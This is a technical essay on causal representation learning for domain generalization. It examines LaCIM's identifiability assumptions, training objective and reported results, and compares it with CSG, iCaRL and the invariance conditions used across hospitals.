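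The probability of a label given the picture, p(y | x), can still change between environments. For the blurred, dog-like shape on snow from the opening example, the correct probability of "dog" is 39% in the first photographer's collection but 98% in the second's, where snow is evidence of a dog. Liu and colleagues make the same point with a scrawled digit that could be a 3 or a 5, where the best reading depends on how common each digit is. They conclude that methods that infer features from the input by the same rule in every environment, such as IRM, rely on a weaker kind of invariance. Causal invariance implies this weaker kind only when the picture fully determines the factors that produced it.

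### What counts as recovering the factors

For their theorem, Sun and colleagues assume that C has a finite number of values, R. Given a value of C and an environment, each number t_i in S or Z follows a distribution from the exponential family, with density

exp( Σ_j T_ij(t_i) Γ_ij + B_i(t_i) − A_i ).

The functions T_ij are called sufficient statistics. The parameters Γ_ij depend on C and the environment, B_i depends on neither, and A_i makes the total probability 1. A normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ² has one statistic, t², with parameter −1/(2σ²). If the mean can also vary, the statistics are t and t².

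Now suppose that two versions of the model fit the data equally well, so that they give the same p^e(x, y) in every training environment. Let s(x) and z(x) be the factors that the first version assigns to a noise-free picture x, and mark everything in the second version with a tilde. The model is identifiable if any two such versions satisfy

T̃^s(s̃(x)) = M_s T^s(s(x)) + a_s,

T̃^z(z̃(x)) = M_z T^z(z(x)) + a_z,

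p̃(y | s̃(x)) = p(y | s(x)).

M_s and M_z are permutation matrices, which only reorder entries, and a_s and a_z are constants. The two versions may order the parts of the animal differently and shift their statistics, but neither can include grass in S. They must also give the same probabilities for the label.

Read strictly, the definition requires slightly more than data can provide. We could double every value of S and adjust the functions for X and Y to halve it again, and no observed distribution would change. But the statistic s² would become 4s², which is neither a reordering nor a shift. The proof establishes a looser result, and Sun and colleagues elsewhere describe the recovery as holding up to permutation and "point-wise transformation". *Latent Covariate Shift* (2022), which presents a later model of the same family, recovers its counterpart of S only up to scaling. Rescaling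 makes no difference to prediction, because a rescaled measure of an ear carries the same information about it.

### The five assumptions

Theorem 4.4 states that the model is identifiable under five assumptions, in addition to the restrictions above. It also requires noise that is simply added on:

X = f_x(S, Z) + ε_x, Y = f_y(S) + ε_y.

The first assumption is that the characteristic functions of the two noise terms (the Fourier transforms of their distributions) are nonzero almost everywhere, as they are for normal noise. The second is that f_x and its first two derivatives are continuous and that both f_x and f_y are invertible. The third is that the statistics of each number are twice differentiable and linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others.

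The fourth assumption, which the proof uses to separate the values of C, is that the possible values of all the statistics fill some open region. This is restrictive, although Sun and colleagues treat it as a technical condition. As t varies, the pair (t, t²) traces a parabola, which does not fill any region of the plane, so the assumption, taken literally, excludes a normal factor whose mean and variance both vary. It allows a normal factor with mean zero and a changing variance. Statisticians have other ways to separate a finite mixture of normal distributions, so the result may still hold in the excluded case even though this proof does not cover it.

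The fifth assumption is that the training environments are diverse enough, which has two parts. One part uses a table of how often each value of C occurs in each environment, with one row per environment and one column per value of C. The table must have full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others.

Suppose one photographer works on sunny days 80% of the time and another 30% of the time, while each kind of day produces the same pictures for both. The rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), and the condition holds. The first collection is then a mixture 0.8 p_sunny + 0.2 p_snowy, the second is 0.3 p_sunny + 0.7 p_snowy, and simple algebra gives

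p_sunny = 1.4 × (first collection) − 0.4 × (second collection).

If 74% of the first collection and 34% of the second are dogs, then 90% of the animals on sunny days are dogs. If both photographers had worked on sunny days 80% of the time, the two rows would be identical and nobody could solve for p_sunny, even with more photographers who had the same habits.

With three kinds of weather, there must be three environments whose weather probabilities are linearly independent. The rows (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) fail because the last is the average of the other two. Replacing the last row with (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) satisfies the condition.

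The other part of the assumption concerns the parameters Γ. If we subtract the parameters for one combination of environment and weather from those for every other combination, the differences must again have full column rank, both for S and for Z. For example, Z might consist of two numbers, the brightness and texture of the scene, each normally distributed with mean zero. The table gives their variances in two cases.

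| Environment and weather | Meets the condition (brightness, texture) | Does not meet it (brightness, texture) |
|---|---|---|
| First photographer, sunny | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| First photographer, snowy | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Second photographer, sunny | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Second photographer, snowy | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |

When the condition holds, the nonzero differences in −1/(2σ²) are (0.25, 0) and (0, 0.25), which are linearly independent. In the other case they are (0.25, 0.25) and (0.375, 0.375), which point in the same direction. Brightness and texture always have equal variances in that case, so rotating the pair by 45 degrees changes none of their distributions, as in the earlier example with an animal and a background. Both cases have two photographers and two kinds of weather, so we can't tell from the number of environments alone whether they are diverse enough.

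There is also a minimum number. If m is the number of environments, and S and Z consist of q_s and q_z numbers with one statistic each, Sun and colleagues give

m ≥ R and m · R ≥ max(q_s, q_z) + 1.

In a slide presentation of the theorem, Sun and colleagues compare values of C only within the same environment, which leads to a stricter count:

m ≥ max(R, q_s/(R − 1), q_z/(R − 1)).

Suppose there are two kinds of weather, and S contains three numbers and Z five. The first count then requires at least three environments, and the second at least five. IRM's linear guarantee would require six environments for five non-invariant features.

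Since R cannot exceed m, the first count also limits the size of the factors. With two environments, S and Z can have at most three dimensions each. LaCIM's network for coloured digits has 32 dimensions for each factor and two training environments, so the theorem does not cover it. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the network may still work, but the theorem would not explain why.

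### How the proof works

The proof compares two versions of the model that fit every training environment. It begins by removing the noise. The distribution of the observed picture is the distribution of f_x(S, Z) blurred by ε_x, and a Fourier transform turns this blurring into multiplication. If F_e and F̃_e are the transforms of the two versions' noise-free distributions and φ is the characteristic function of the noise, then

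F_e(ω) φ(ω) = F̃_e(ω) φ(ω).

Dividing by φ shows that the noise-free distributions also agree. This requires φ to be nonzero almost everywhere. It also requires both versions to have the same noise distribution, which the proof assumes.

The next step compares environments. In the simplest case, each environment has its own single value of C. The logarithm of the density of a noise-free picture then includes terms from f_x and B_i, which depend on the picture but not on the environment. Subtracting the first environment's log density from that of environment e cancels them. Writing ΔΓ_e for the difference in parameters, what remains is

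T^s(s) · ΔΓ^s_e + T^z(z) · ΔΓ^z_e = T̃^s(s̃) · ΔΓ̃^s_e + T̃^z(z̃) · ΔΓ̃^z_e + constant.

At this point S and Z could still be mixed, since only their sum has to match. The label separates them. Y depends on S and not on Z, so the same two steps applied to Y give

T^s(s) · ΔΓ^s_e = T̃^s(s̃) · ΔΓ̃^s_e + constant.

Subtracting this from the previous equation leaves one that contains only Z. Each additional environment adds another pair of equations, and the full-rank condition ensures that enough of them are independent to solve for the statistics. The statistics of S in one version are then a linear function of its statistics in the other, plus a constant, and the same is true of Z.

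The last step uses derivatives to show that the linear function cannot mix numbers within S. If each number has only one statistic, that statistic must not be monotonic, which allows t² but rules out t. Without this step, the proof would recover S and Z only as blocks, which is still enough for prediction.

When C has several values in each environment, the proof first separates them, as in the calculation of p_sunny. As written, this step treats the distributions of S and Z given C as the same in every environment. But the arrows D → S and D → Z in the graph allow those distributions to change.

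### What invertibility requires

If f_x is invertible, a noise-free picture determines both the animal and the scene. Liu and colleagues explain that without some such assumption, Z could contain numbers that f_x ignores, and no data would reveal them. Sun and colleagues consider the assumption natural because autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it, recover the original well. But good reconstruction shows only that a few numbers can describe the picture, not that the true factors can be recovered from it. For example, if a bush hides the whole animal, a dog and a cat produce the same picture, so f_x has no inverse.

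The requirement on f_y is stronger. A smooth function with a smooth inverse cannot change the number of dimensions, so S must contain exactly as many numbers as Y. If the label Y is a single measurement, such as blood pressure, S must be a single number. Blood pressure may have many causes, but the model would have to combine them into that one number.

Liu and colleagues relax this a little by requiring only that their label function give different outputs for different values of S, so S can have fewer dimensions than Y but not more. They also allow class labels directly, by letting the function output the probability of each class. With two classes there is only one free probability, so S can still have only one dimension. Two dogs that are equally likely to get the label "dog" must then have the same S, even if one has unusual ears and the other an unusual tail. S may be enough for prediction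 in this case, but a user would learn little from it about what makes an animal look like a dog.

The assumption also largely explains why S can be separated from Z. Under these conditions, Liu and colleagues prove that a single training environment is enough to keep Z out of S, provided that the two factors have a smooth joint distribution that rules out a deterministic link between them. IRM has trouble with too few environments, but the noise-free case shows why one can be enough here. The average label for a picture x is f_y(s(x)), whatever the scene, and since f_y is invertible, that average determines S. Ordinary training with unlimited data would learn the same function, as long as every combination of animal and scene sometimes occurred. The grass helps a classifier only because pictures are blurred, animals are partly hidden or data are limited.

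With the additional environments, Sun and colleagues recover for LaCIM each number in both S and Z, up to the order of the numbers. The single-environment theorem recovers only S as a block, and the learned Z may still contain information about the animal.

Predictions can still be wrong after S is identified, because a noisy picture leaves some doubt about the value of S. For small noise, Liu and colleagues derive an approximate bound on the squared prediction error in a new environment. The bound is proportional to the square of the noise variance and to a measure of how much the distribution of S and Z has changed. If the noise is large, a reversal in the link between animals and backgrounds can cause large errors.

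### Class labels and approximation

Theorem 4.5 extends the analysis to class labels such as "dog" and "cat", which Theorem 4.4 does not cover because a function from continuous factors to two classes has no inverse. It also allows a wider range of smooth distributions for S and Z. It states that for any tolerance ε > 0, some identifiable model from the restricted family has a distribution of pictures and labels within ε of the true one in every training environment.

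The proof replaces each class label with a continuous approximation. It adds random noise to each class's score and passes the scores through a function whose output approaches a selection of one class as a temperature parameter falls to zero. It also approximates the distributions of S and Z by exponential families with more and more statistics.

A model can be arbitrarily close to identifiable models without being identifiable itself. For example, two independent factors with the same normal distribution cannot be distinguished from a rotated pair. But if the factors combine linearly and both distributions are changed even very slightly so that they are no longer normal, standard results make the factors identifiable up to order and scale. So even when a model is close to an identifiable one, another model with different factors may fit the observed data just as closely.

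The approximation also makes the conditions of Theorem 4.4 harder to meet. More statistics require more environments, but a training set has a fixed number of them. With 14 environments and ten numbers in S, the first count allows at most 19 statistics for each number. Using several statistics per number also conflicts with the fourth assumption as stated. The approximate labels still need an invertible label function, so the restriction on the size of S remains.

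### Where the guarantee stops

If every dog appears on grass and every cat on snow, no method can determine from the data whether the label refers to the animal or the background. Sun and colleagues explicitly exclude this case, stating that S cannot be identified if it has a deterministic relationship with Z.

Links that are almost deterministic, or environments that are almost the same, satisfy the theorem but cause difficulties with real data. Suppose the two photographers work on sunny days 80% and 79% of the time. The frequency table still has full rank, and the calculation from before becomes

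p_sunny = 21 × (first collection) − 20 × (second collection).

A sampling error of one percentage point in the first collection now shifts the estimate by 21 points. Sun and colleagues note that the diversity condition fails only in exceptional cases, which is true of exact failure. But the theorem assumes that the distributions in the training environments are known exactly. It does not give the size of the error for a finite number of pictures or show that training will find the best-fitting model.

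Results for finite samples are rare even in much simpler settings. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) write in *Beyond identifiability* that basic questions about estimation are poorly understood even for linear models. The one earlier error bound they know of shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. They prove their own bounds for observations that are a linear, noise-free mixture of hidden factors. Each environment intervenes on several factors at once, and the number of environments only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of factors. For any two factors, one environment must intervene on the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Their model has no label and no nonlinear image generator, so the bounds do not carry over to LaCIM.

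The recovered factors are also unnamed. Someone would have to look at how pictures change with each number in S to decide whether it represents ears, outline or something that people have no word for. S contains whatever causes the label under the assumed graph, which may not be what a user had in mind. If the people who wrote the labels called an animal a wolf partly because it stood in snow, then snow belongs in S, and a model that used it would have learned the labels correctly.

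Finally, the whole approach depends on p(y | s) being the same in every environment, an assumption that *Latent Covariate Shift* keeps. In the earlier case of two hospitals with different diagnostic criteria, suppose one diagnoses the disease at a severity score of 5 or higher and the other at 7 or higher. Patients with a score of 6 always receive the diagnosis at the first hospital and never at the second. If both hospitals have equally many such patients, the best shared estimate for them is 50%, which is wrong at both. Recovering the severity perfectly would not help, because D now affects Y directly and the graph has no arrow from D to Y.

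## How LaCIM is trained and how it performed

LaCIM's identifiability theorem applies to models that fit every training environment exactly. To find such a model in practice, Sun and colleagues adapted the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks that learns to describe data with a few hidden numbers. They tested their version on simulated data, photographs, coloured digits and brain scans.

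### From an autoencoder to LaCIM

One half of a VAE, the decoder, turns a list of hidden numbers v into a distribution over pictures, p(x | v). A prior p(v) specifies how common each v is. Ideally, training would adjust the decoder to make the training pictures as probable as possible. But the probability of a single picture is

p(x) = ∫ p(x | v) p(v) dv,

and almost every v in this integral produces a picture that looks nothing like x, so computing it directly would take far too long. The other half of the VAE, the encoder q(v | x), proposes values of v that could plausibly have produced x. For any encoder,

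log p(x) ≥ E_q[ log p(x | v) ] − KL( q(v | x) ‖ p(v) ).

The expectation is high when the decoder can rebuild the picture from the encoder's proposals. KL measures how far one distribution is from another, so subtracting it keeps the proposals close to the prior. The two sides are equal when the encoder gives the exact probability of every v for that picture. Training adjusts both networks to raise the right-hand side, which improves the decoder and makes the encoder more accurate.

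LaCIM divides v into s and z, and adds a network that predicts the label from s alone. All environments share the decoder p(x | s, z) and the label predictor p(y | s), the two invariant distributions in LaCIM's graph. Each environment e has its own prior p^e(s, z) and encoder q^e(s, z | x). In the coloured-digit network, the encoders share their early layers and split into one branch per environment.

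During training the label is known, and it also provides evidence about s. Bayes' rule combines it with the encoder's proposals:

q^e(s, z | x, y) = q^e(s, z | x) · p(y | s) / q^e(y | x),

where q^e(y | x) is the average of p(y | s) over the proposals. When this expression replaces the encoder in the bound, p(y | s) cancels inside the logarithm. The loss for one training example is then

− log q^e(y | x) − E[ w(s) · log( p(x | s, z) p^e(s, z) / q^e(s, z | x) ) ],

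with w(s) = p(y | s) / q^e(y | x) and the expectation taken over the encoder's proposals. Sun and colleagues average this loss within each environment and add up the averages.

The part before the expectation is the usual classification loss for an encoder followed by a label predictor. Inside the expectation, p(x | s, z) is higher when the reconstruction is better, and the ratio of prior to encoder corresponds to the KL term. The weight w(s) is larger for values of s that make the label more likely. Suppose the encoder gives a dog-like s a probability of 60% and a cat-like s 40%. The label predictor gives "dog" a probability of 90% for the dog-like s and 20% for the cat-like one. Then q^e(dog | x) is 0.62. If the label is "dog", the weights are 1.45 and 0.32, so the decoder learns mainly from the dog-like s.

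No part of the loss directly penalizes encoding grass in s, and the classification loss even encourages it, since grass helps predict the training labels. LaCIM relies on the shared networks to keep the factors apart. If the theorem's conditions hold, a model that mixes grass into s should be unable to fit every environment exactly.

The prior can also weaken the separation. An appendix by Sun and colleagues describes an alternative prior that starts with independent, normally distributed numbers and transforms them differently in each environment, with one function for s and another for z. The coloured-digit network includes these functions. But independent numbers remain independent when separate functions transform them, so this prior cannot represent a correlation between digit and colour within an environment, even though colour matches the label 95% of the time in one training environment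 and 99% in the other. The encoder can still produce correlated values of s and z, but the loss penalizes departures from the prior.

### Predicting the label of a new picture

A picture from a new environment has no encoder of its own, and an encoder from a training environment would bring along that environment's correlations. A picture with only two numbers shows the problem. Let

x₁ = s + noise, x₂ = z + noise,

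where x₁ stands for the animal, x₂ for the background, and s, z and both noises have variance 1. If everything is normally distributed and the correlation between s and z is 0.8 in one environment and −0.8 in another, the best estimates of s are

0.40 x₁ + 0.24 x₂ and 0.40 x₁ − 0.24 x₂.

Both estimates use the background, in opposite directions. In a new environment where s and z are independent, the best estimate is 0.5 x₁.

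LaCIM instead searches for the s and z from which the shared decoder best reproduces the picture, and then predicts the label from s. In the example, the best reproduction has s = x₁ and z = x₂, so the background does not affect s. The published objective is to maximize

log p(x | s, z) + λ_s ‖s‖² + λ_z ‖z‖²,

with positive λ_s and λ_z. Sun and colleagues explain that the added terms keep s and z at a reasonable scale, but as printed they reward large values. If x₁ = 2 and λ_s = 0.25, the printed formula gives s = 4, whereas a minus sign would give s = 1.33. With λ_s above 0.5, the printed objective has no maximum at all.

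The plus signs are almost certainly a misprint. In their slides, Sun and colleagues multiply p(x | s, z) by a power of a prior in which s and z are independent. If that prior is a standard normal distribution, taking logarithms turns the prior term into a penalty on ‖s‖² and ‖z‖². The appendix to the 2020 version omits the norms from the formula but uses weight decay, which shrinks s and z towards zero at every step.

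The search may also depend on the training encoders. In the main description, it picks the best of a set of random candidates and refines it with Adam, a standard optimization method. But in the appendix, Sun and colleagues start from proposals by the training environments' encoders and take 50 steps with a learning rate of 0.002. Adam usually changes a number by no more than about the learning rate in each step, so the whole search would move each number in s by roughly 0.1 at most. Accuracy on the coloured digits rose during the search, so even these small changes helped. But if an encoder's proposal depended on colour, the final s could too.

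### The simulation

Sun and colleagues tested LaCIM on simulated data so that they could compare the learned factors with the true ones. S, Z and Y had two dimensions each and X had four, and random networks generated X and Y. They trained LaCIM with three or five environments, keeping the total number of samples the same, and compared it with a version trained on pooled data without environment labels. They scored each model by the average correlation between true and learned dimensions, paired to make that average as high as possible, so a score of 1 would mean perfect recovery.

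Over 100 runs (20 on each of five datasets), the average scores were:

| Training | Causal factor S | Non-causal factor Z |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Three environments | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Five environments | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Knowing the environments clearly helped. Going from three to five improved only the recovery of Z, which the label predictor does not use.

The simulated data do not meet the conditions of the theorem that Sun and colleagues present them as verifying. The theorem requires the hidden confounder C to take a finite number of values and the noise in X to be additive. In the simulation, C is normally distributed and the amount of noise in X depends on S and Z. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the training method can work outside those conditions than that the theorem is correct.

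The score also can't show whether the learned S is free of Z. In the simulation, C influences both factors, so a learned S that contained some of Z could still correlate well with the true S. A more direct check would be to change the true Z while holding the true S fixed, and measure how much the learned S changes.

### Accuracy in new environments

Sun and colleagues used photographs of cats and dogs on grass or snow from NICO, a collection that records each object's surroundings. In the training environments, cats made up 40% to 90% of the animals on grass, and dogs made up 60% to 90% of those on snow. In the test environment, 80% of the animals on grass were dogs and 80% of those on snow were cats. A classifier that had learned to label animals on grass as cats and animals on snow as dogs would be right 20% of the time in the test environment.

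The Alzheimer's test was to classify brain scans as Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or neither. The researchers divided 317 scans into two training environments and a test environment, once by age and once by the level of tau, a protein used as a marker of the disease. In the age split, the average age was about 69 and 73 in the training environments and 82 in the test environment.

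The comparison included ordinary training, IRM, and an autoencoder identical to LaCIM except that it predicted the label from all the hidden numbers instead of from s alone. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs, with the reported spread.

| Test | Ordinary training | IRM | Autoencoder without the split | LaCIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, 8 environments | 60.3 ± 2.8 | 61.4 ± 3.8 | 60.4 ± 2.1 | 63.2 ± 1.7 |
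| Cats and dogs, 14 environments | 59.3 ± 2.1 | 62.8 ± 4.6 | 64.3 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 2.2 |
| Coloured digits | 91.9 ± 0.9 | 92.9 ± 1.2 | 93.6 ± 0.9 | 96.6 ± 0.3 |
| Alzheimer's, split by age | 62.1 ± 3.2 | 62.2 ± 2.6 | 62.7 ± 2.5 | 63.8 ± 1.1 |
| Alzheimer's, split by tau | 64.3 ± 1.0 | 65.2 ± 1.1 | 66.6 ± 0.8 | 67.3 ± 0.9 |

LaCIM had the highest average in every test. It also beat three other methods. The closest of these on the photographs reached 64.8% with 14 environments, though with a spread of 7.7 points. In a separate test on detecting manipulated videos, LaCIM scored 84.5%, against 83.4% for IRM and 82.8% for ordinary training.

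Comparing LaCIM with the unsplit autoencoder shows how much of the improvement comes from separating S and Z. Across the five rows, LaCIM beat ordinary training by an average of 3.9 points. About half of that gain comes from replacing ordinary training with the unsplit autoencoder. The other half comes from separating S and Z, which added between 0.7 and 3.0 points in each row. If the spreads are standard deviations, the gain from separation on the photographs and digits is larger than random variation between runs would normally produce. The evidence from the brain scans is weaker because the test set for the split by age has only 63 scans. LaCIM's advantage of 1.1 points over the unsplit autoencoder there amounts to less than one scan. Always answering "mild cognitive impairment" would be right for 56% of those scans.

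Sun and colleagues suggest that LaCIM improved with 14 environments because the theorem's diversity condition becomes easier to meet. But the autoencoder without the split, to which the theorem does not apply, gained more from the extra environments (3.9 points, compared with 3.2 for LaCIM). More varied training data may simply have helped both models. All the accuracies on the photographs are low, given that guessing between two animals would give 50%. Much of the remaining error could come from difficulty in telling cats from dogs, whatever the background.

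Other researchers have continued to work on separating such factors. In *Domain generalization via content factors isolation*, Gao, Bondell and colleagues (2025) propose a two-level latent variable model because traditional methods often cannot distinguish features specific to the label from features related to the environment.

### Why these coloured digits are an easy test

LaCIM's highest accuracy, 96.6%, comes from a version of the coloured digits with no label noise. A network that recognises the digits can therefore reach perfect accuracy in both training and test. Colour predicts the label correctly 95% of the time in one training environment, 99% in the other and 10% at test. Ordinary training therefore favours learning the digits, and its 91.9% test accuracy shows that it mostly did learn them. In the IRM version, where a quarter of the labels are flipped, colour predicts the training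 labels better than the digits do.

LaCIM still cut the error rate by more than half, from 8.1% to 3.4%. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from colour, because the results, unlike those of the original IRM experiment, do not include a network trained on greyscale digits.

Sun and colleagues left the labels unflipped because, in their view, flipping makes the label merely correlated with the digit instead of caused by it. However, LaCIM's graph allows a noisy label. IRM's version conflicts with the graph more seriously because it bases the colour on the flipped label. Colour then provides information about the label even when the digit is known, whereas in LaCIM's graph Z provides no further information about the label once S is known.

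A modified LaCIM, tested on digits with flipped labels, used the same encoder for S in every environment and added a penalty when the environments' predicted labels differed. Over three runs with two training environments, it scored 67.6 ± 1.4%, compared with 67.2 ± 3.8% for IRM. With four environments, LaCIM scored 69.5% and IRM 69.4%. When colour was the stronger clue, then, LaCIM needed an invariance penalty and did about as well as IRM, with less variation between runs.

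### Interpolated digits and gradient maps

Sun and colleagues also argue that LaCIM learns more explainable features than ordinary training. Their evidence from the digits is a set of pictures that the decoder generated as they gradually changed one factor and held the other fixed. Changing S turned a 0 into a 7. Changing one of the numbers in S added the dash that some people draw through a 7, and changing another removed the left side of the 0. Changing Z turned red digits green, and Z also contained other properties, such as the digit's width.

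These pictures show what the decoder has learned to associate with each factor, which gives some idea of what its values mean. But they do not measure what determines the prediction for a real digit. The search could assign different values of S to a red 7 and a green 7, even if changing S in the decoder has no visible effect on colour. Recolouring real digits and recording how often the predicted label changes would test this directly.

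For the cats and dogs, the evidence is a set of heat maps showing how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen number inside the network. LaCIM's maps concentrate on the animal, while those for ordinary training include more of the background. However, the maps measure different quantities for the two models. For LaCIM, Sun and colleagues chose the single number in S that correlated most strongly with the label. For ordinary training, their main text describes the derivative of the class score, which combines everything the network uses to predict the class, but their appendix describes a unit in one of the network's later layers. The number chosen from S could respond only to the animal even if other numbers in S, which the label predictor also uses, respond to the grass.

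The maps may also explain the wrong computation. LaCIM's prediction uses the s found by the search, so a map of the prediction would have to show how the result of the search changes with the picture. If F is the objective of the search and v = (s, z), the derivative of an exact solution is

dv/dx = − (∂²F/∂v²)⁻¹ (∂²F/∂v∂x).

The appendix describes a derivative of "the s layer", which suggests that the researchers differentiated the encoder instead. A map of the encoder can differ considerably from a map of the search. In the earlier example with two numbers, the encoder's estimate in the first environment was 0.40 x₁ + 0.24 x₂, so its map would give the background more than half as much weight as the animal. The search gave s = x₁, so its map would give the background no weight. A map could therefore be faithful to the encoder and still misrepresent the prediction. If the search starts from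 the encoder's proposal and stays close to it, the encoder also affects the prediction, and a faithful map would have to include both steps.

The maps are plausible explanations, but Sun and colleagues did not measure whether they are faithful. In an experiment that comes closer to such a test, they made 120 pictures by combining the animal from one photograph with the scene from another. If LaCIM relied on the animal and could recognize it reliably, the new scene should have made little difference. LaCIM classified 55% of the pictures correctly, while IRM and the four other methods scored 49% or 50%. Random guessing would get at least 55% right about one time in six. Pasting an animal into a new scene can leave unnatural edges, which may have made the pictures harder for every method to classify, so the result does not prove that LaCIM was using the background. But it gives little support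 to the idea, based on the maps, that LaCIM had learned to recognize the animal.

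## Choosing among causal graphs: patients from several hospitals

LaCIM's graph makes the stable factor a cause of the label. In medicine the arrow often points the other way, because a disease produces the symptoms that lead to its diagnosis. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts patients' outcomes from the records of several hospitals. The disease causes symptoms, a biomarker and the diagnosis share a genetic cause, and vital signs respond to both the disease and its unrecorded severity. A method that looks for stable features has to specify which distribution should be stable, and the right choice depends on how the features relate to the disease.

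### Three conditions that conflict

Let Φ(X) be the representation that a model computes from a patient's record, Y the diagnosis and E the hospital. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "given". Researchers have built methods around each of these conditions:

- Conditional invariance, Φ(X) ⊥ E | Y: among patients with the same diagnosis, the representation has the same distribution at every hospital.
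- Predictive invariance, Y ⊥ E | Φ(X): patients with the same representation have the same probability of disease at every hospital. IRM aims for a weaker version of this.
- Marginal invariance, Φ(X) ⊥ E: over all patients, the representation has the same distribution at every hospital.

In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) match each condition to a causal graph. One of their examples is a system that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. The lighting in the room affected the photographs but not the disease. If staff left the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight, lighting would still predict the disease, and how well it did so could vary between clinics.

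This graph is anti-causal because the disease damages the blood vessels that appear in the photograph. It implies conditional invariance for the features that lighting does not affect. In a confounded-descendant graph, the stable features are the causes of the label, which implies predictive invariance. In a confounded-outcome graph, the stable features also cause the label, but a hidden factor that varies between environments also affects it, so only marginal invariance holds in general.

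Behnam and Wang's clinical example fits these graphs only loosely. Their biomarker shares a cause with the diagnosis but need not cause it, and their vital signs are partly effects of the disease. The table therefore uses simpler features, with hypothetical figures for two hospitals of equal size. The symptom occurs in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, and the hospitals' disease rates are 20% and 60%. The risk factor in the next row causes the disease in 90% of patients who have it, and 10% of the other patients also develop the disease. In the last row, an unrecorded cause is more common at the second hospital and raises the disease rate there by 20 points, both among patients with the recorded risk factor and among those without it.

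| Feature | Share of all patients with it | Share of ill patients with it | Disease rate among those with it | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 26%, 58% | 90%, 90% | 69%, 93% | 90% | 60% |
| Risk factor | 20%, 60% | 69%, 93% | 90%, 90% | 90% | 58% |
| Risk factor, plus an unrecorded cause | 50%, 50% | 88%, 75% | 70%, 90% | 80% | 50% |

The symptom satisfies only conditional invariance, and the risk factor satisfies only marginal invariance. A representation of a single yes-or-no feature can only keep it or discard it, so a method that enforces marginal invariance on the symptom has to discard it. The model then predicts "healthy" for everyone, and its average accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. Enforcing conditional invariance on the risk factor would lower accuracy similarly.

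The three conditions conflict because the hospitals have different disease rates. If the rates were equal, the symptom would satisfy all three. Fairness researchers study the same conditions, with a sensitive attribute such as gender in place of the hospital, and have proved that all three can hold together only in special cases.

Wang and Veitch warn that the wrong condition can even increase a model's reliance on spurious features. Suppose one clinic has more eye disease and darker photographs than another. The average amount of visible damage differs between the clinics, which violates marginal invariance. But a score that adds damage and brightness could have the same average at both, so a method that matches averages could favor a score that uses brightness.

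Even the right condition is only a partial check. Any representation that lighting cannot affect will satisfy it, but some that depend on lighting may satisfy it too, so passing the test would not justify telling a doctor that the model ignores the lighting. Satisfying the condition also does not always make predictions stable. In the last row of the table, a patient with the risk factor has a 70% chance of disease at one hospital and 90% at the other, so no single probability is right for both.

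### LaCIM and two relatives

LaCIM's causal factor S satisfies predictive invariance, because p(y | s) is the same in every environment. It generally violates the other two conditions, because the environment can change how common each value of S is.

Liu and colleagues point out that an estimate of S from a noisy image need not satisfy predictive invariance, even when S and the non-causal factor are independent. For example, if a dark patch on a scan could be either a lesion or a shadow, it is weaker evidence of a lesion at a hospital whose scanner often produces shadows.

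Liu and colleagues' own model, the Causal Semantic Generative model (CSG), has the same arrows from the hidden factors to the input and label, but does not attribute the correlation between the factors to a confounder. Sun and colleagues present LaCIM as an extension of CSG to several environments. CSG can learn from a single hospital, but it must fit the training distribution exactly and needs the assumptions described earlier, chiefly additive noise, an invertible image function and no deterministic link between the factors. Liu and colleagues' intuition is that the background varies even among pictures of the same kind of animal, so mixing it into S would make S a noisier predictor of the label and worsen the fit.

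One version of CSG predicts in an unknown environment by replacing the learned joint distribution of the factors with the product of their separate distributions. In the earlier two-number example, this gives the estimate 0.5 x₁, which ignores the background.

Liu and colleagues tested CSG on handwritten zeros and ones. In the training pictures, the zeros were shifted about five pixels in one direction and the ones about five pixels in the other. On unshifted digits, ordinary training scored 42.9% and one version of CSG scored 82.6%. On digits shifted randomly, with a standard deviation of two pixels, they scored 47.8% and 62.3%. Another version, which also used unlabelled test pictures to learn the new distribution of the factors, scored 97.6% on the unshifted digits and 72.0% on the randomly shifted ones.

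Invariant Causal Representation Learning (iCaRL), the method in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), allows more kinds of relationship than LaCIM. A hidden factor can cause the label, result from it or merely correlate with it, and the factors can influence one another. A patient's record could therefore reflect both risk factors and symptoms, whereas LaCIM's graph has no hidden factor that the label causes.

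This requires a different set of assumptions. The model can have no unobserved confounders beyond its own factors. Given the label and environment, the factors must follow an exponential-family distribution, and that distribution must vary enough between combinations of label and environment. If it has k sufficient statistics, the theorem requires k + 1 suitable combinations. Each factor has at least two statistics, so ten factors need at least 21 combinations, or 11 hospitals if the label is yes or no.

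iCaRL then looks for pairs of factors that become more dependent once the label is known, which is a sign that both cause it. For example, suppose infections and allergies are unrelated but both cause coughs. Among people with a cough, those without an infection are more likely to have an allergy. The final classifier uses only the causes. That secures predictive invariance, but it throws away the symptoms, which may be the best evidence available.

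The experimental support is weak. In one simulation, the label had one cause and one effect, and a random neural network mixed the two into ten observed numbers. When the effect became much noisier at test time, iCaRL's mean squared error was 28.2, compared with 149.6 for IRM and 220.8 for ordinary training. But the label had a variance of 1, so all three did far worse than always predicting zero, which would have given an error of about 1. With a linear mixture, iCaRL's error was 1.01, about the same as predicting zero, while IRM and ordinary training had almost no error.

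### Letting the data choose

Behnam and Wang's method, SaCRL, considers all three conditions during training and favours the one the data can satisfy. It relies on the pattern in the table, where a representation that predicts well can satisfy the condition that matches the true graph but must lose useful information to satisfy another.

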